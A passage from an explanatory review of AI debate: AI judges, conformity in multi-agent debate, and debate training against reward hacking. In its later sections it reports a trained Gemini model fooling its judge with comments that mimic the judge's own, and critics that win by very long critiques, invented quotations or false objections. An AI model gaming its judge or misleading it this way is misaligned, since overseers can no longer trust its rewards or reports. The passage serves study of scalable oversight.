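Debate had mixed effects when Carro and colleagues replaced the human judges with AI models. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance.

To imitate a misconception, the researchers told some models to hold the false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers had told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

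Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judges that imitated their human participants, including their beliefs about COVID-19, reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for people. But a model that plays a skeptic may still draw on accurate information, so it is an imperfect substitute for a person who believes the myth.

Adding AI judges helped little. Carro's panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), using five copies of a small Qwen model instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the copies tended to make the same mistakes.

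### Models that share a misconception

Multi-agent debate is a different procedure, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. There may be no separate judge. Estornell and Liu (2024) studied debates in which most of the models start with the same wrong answer. *Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how models that were right then tend to switch to the majority's answer.

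Estornell and Liu's analysis separates a model's own leaning from the influence of the other answers. In a simplified case where the others all repeat one myth,

odds of accepting the myth = own odds × sᵐ

where m is the number of other models and s measures how strongly each of their answers points to the myth. Suppose a model thinks there is a 20% chance that the ten percent figure is true, which gives odds of 1 to 4, and s is 2. Three models repeating the myth raise the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, and five raise them to 8 to 1, or 89%. The model treats each answer as separate evidence. If the others had all learned the myth from the same articles, their agreement should count only once, which would raise its belief to just 33%.

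Estornell and Liu remove near-duplicate answers so that repetition counts for less. Jin and colleagues instead give each model a memory of past debates. When most models agree, the memory can supply cases where a similar majority was wrong. It also marks answers as low-confidence if they come from models that did badly in similar debates. They proved that giving the mistaken models a weight α below 1 slows the shift toward the majority's answer by replacing m with αm. In the example, with α at 0.5, three mistaken models would raise belief in the myth to 41% instead of 67%, but five would still raise it to 59%. The method consistently beat the alternatives they tested on four benchmarks, including TruthfulQA.

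Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, trained a controller to choose which other answers each model should read. They reported better accuracy with less generated text on mathematics and question-answering tasks. But both the controller and Jin's memory need feedback on which earlier debates ended with the right answer. Jin's team took this feedback from benchmark labels. If a company instead used consensus labels that endorsed popular myths, the memory would record the mistaken majority as reliable, which could strengthen the error it was meant to correct.

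*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (Kim and Torr, 2025) addresses questions that assume a myth, such as "Which health risks of the flavoring MSG has science proven?" Its method changes one model's internal activity by several amounts and combines the results. It matched or beat multi-agent debate with much less computation. The method can reduce the influence of a slanted question, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

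Some models rarely change their answers during a discussion. In Qian's *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), models discussed 50 opinion questions and kept their original choice in over 90% of comparisons, even when they expressed disagreement. Models may behave differently on factual questions, but if they don't change their answers, a vote after the discussion will give much the same result as a vote before it.

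Using different models as judges may help. When Carro's AI judges discussed their verdicts in panels of three copies of the same model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7%. In mixed panels, these rates were 18.7% and 25.8%. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also gave the judges in mixed panels different demographic personas, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from using different models.

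### From verdicts to rewards

Debate could improve a reward model even if most judges still chose the falsehood. In the earlier calculation, when 80% of labelers preferred a false answer and β was 0.1, its share of the assistant's answers rose from 1% to over 99.9%. If debate reduced the 80% to 56%, as it did for Carro's judges with the false general belief, the assistant would give the false answer about 9% of the time. This benefit depends on training the reward model on every vote, because the majority label would still be wrong. Carro's debaters were not trained to persuade these judges, and such training could make the false side more persuasive.

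In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate produces better labels, but did not train a model on them. A weaker AI judge decided whether a stronger model had correctly solved a programming or logic problem. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its own answer. In debate, a critic also agreed or disagreed with that answer. The judge's score gave equal weight to right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, and had no clear effect for the other two pairs.

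In this small set, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. A critic that also believed the ten percent figure would not meet the first condition. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a company could get most of the benefit from a single critique.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker judge model that did not change during training. Without a critic, the Gemini model learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments that imitated the judge's own. This happened in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

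Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and at 74.7% with one, and with the critic it stayed near that peak. Training on known correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the two-point gain, because a company without known correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, so the researchers limited them to between 50 and 150 words. When they made the judge weaker, the critic often invented quotations. A rebuttal from the first debater partly made up for the weaker judge, although that debater also became more aggressive.

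The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but the critics rarely did so late in training because they earned rewards only for convincing the judge that an answer was wrong. With a judge who believes the ten percent figure, a critic trained this way would earn rewards for defending the myth whenever the other system corrected it. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding critics for leading the judge to the right verdict, using known answers, but these critics improved only slowly.

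Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and co-authors, in which training also made answers more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections. Wells's team used easier problems and limited how much the model could reason, which may partly explain the difference in results.

These experiments leave open whether debate training works when the judge believes a popular myth. A judge can check a mathematical argument step by step and probably has no long-held belief about the answer. To test this directly, researchers could recruit labelers who believe particular myths, train one reward model on their ordinary preferences and another on their choices after debate, and compare the assistants trained with each.
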